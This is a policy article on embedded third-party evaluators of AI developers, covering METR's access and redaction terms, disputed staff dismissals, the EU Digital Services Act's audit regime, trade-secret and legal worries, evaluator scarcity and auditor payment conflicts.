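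Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in a lower tier do narrower studies and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. That chapter matters for Opus 5.5 too, because Anthropic also judged that model to be below its threshold for novel weapons.

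These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR called for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about what evaluators hadn't been able to see. Engineers are less likely to mention problems, such as a monitoring alert that everyone ignores, if the company can sit in on every interview.

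CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. One of the dismissed employees, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, embedded evaluators lose much of their advantage if staff avoid them.

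Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, what the agents can access, and whether its models are aligned. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. If other measures failed, the worst cases would eventually go to a government body. At present, a developer can learn of a serious fault from an embedded evaluator and choose not to fix it, and a regulator may not hear about it.

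### What Europe tried with platforms

The European Union has already combined compulsory self-assessment with outside audits for technology companies. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and publish reports of both. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and in the 12 months before the audit, the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the matters being audited.

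The first reports became public in late 2024. In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, an alliance of campaigning organisations, published an initial analysis of the risk assessments. The group found that platforms had not adequately examined how their design choices, such as the algorithms that recommend posts, contribute to harm. It also found that platforms gave too little data for outsiders to verify that their countermeasures worked, and little evidence that they had meaningfully consulted outside groups.

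The group favours stricter control of platforms, and it read only the public versions, from which companies may remove confidential material. Its findings still fit the pattern in infrastructure. A platform that has to write about risk will find it easier to discuss what users post than the recommendation algorithm that brings in much of its revenue. Similarly, an AI developer may find it easier to discuss misuse by customers than its own dependence on AI agents. The Act introduced the duties to assess risk and to pay for an audit at the same time, so this experience doesn't show what the audits added.

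The platforms choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform there. But the Act lets approved researchers request internal data from large platforms to study systemic risks. This could give regulators a second source that neither the platform nor its auditor has selected. The American state laws on AI don't give researchers this right.

### Secrets, staff and money

Developers have reasonable worries about giving outside evaluators access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models would be valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than remote testing, because the company doesn't have to send credentials over the internet. But evaluators on site may overhear conversations unrelated to their work. Companies can reduce these risks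 with supervised rooms, company laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor.

Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information. A person familiar with AI companies' dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for assessing a model's risks. METR's access excludes model architecture, so it may be unable to explain, or even notice, a risk that depends on a design choice. Its right to object publicly to redactions helps only with information it has seen.

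Developers also have a legal reason to be cautious about inviting evaluators in. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that accepts evaluators may similarly be creating evidence for a future lawsuit, a risk its competitors can avoid by refusing. This is an argument for requiring all large developers to accept evaluators, so that the most open company is not at a legal disadvantage.

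There may not be enough evaluators to check a developer's self-assessment from inside the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell works for a company that sells security services, but his concern is reasonable. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, who can draw on decades of established practice. Few organisations are qualified to do this work on AI, and each evaluator who moves into a company leaves fewer people to test models before release.

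METR takes no payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR needs the developer's permission to do its work, and a company that dislikes a report could offer less access next time.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more worrying. Anthropic will pay directly for embedded evaluations by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose from a damning report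 than METR does.

Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of such financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The obvious model is Gujarat's combination of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, which a levy on large developers could fund. Random assignment would be hard to arrange while so few organisations can do the work, but central payment needs no extra evaluators, so a government could start with that. Illinois will need auditors for its developers from 2027.
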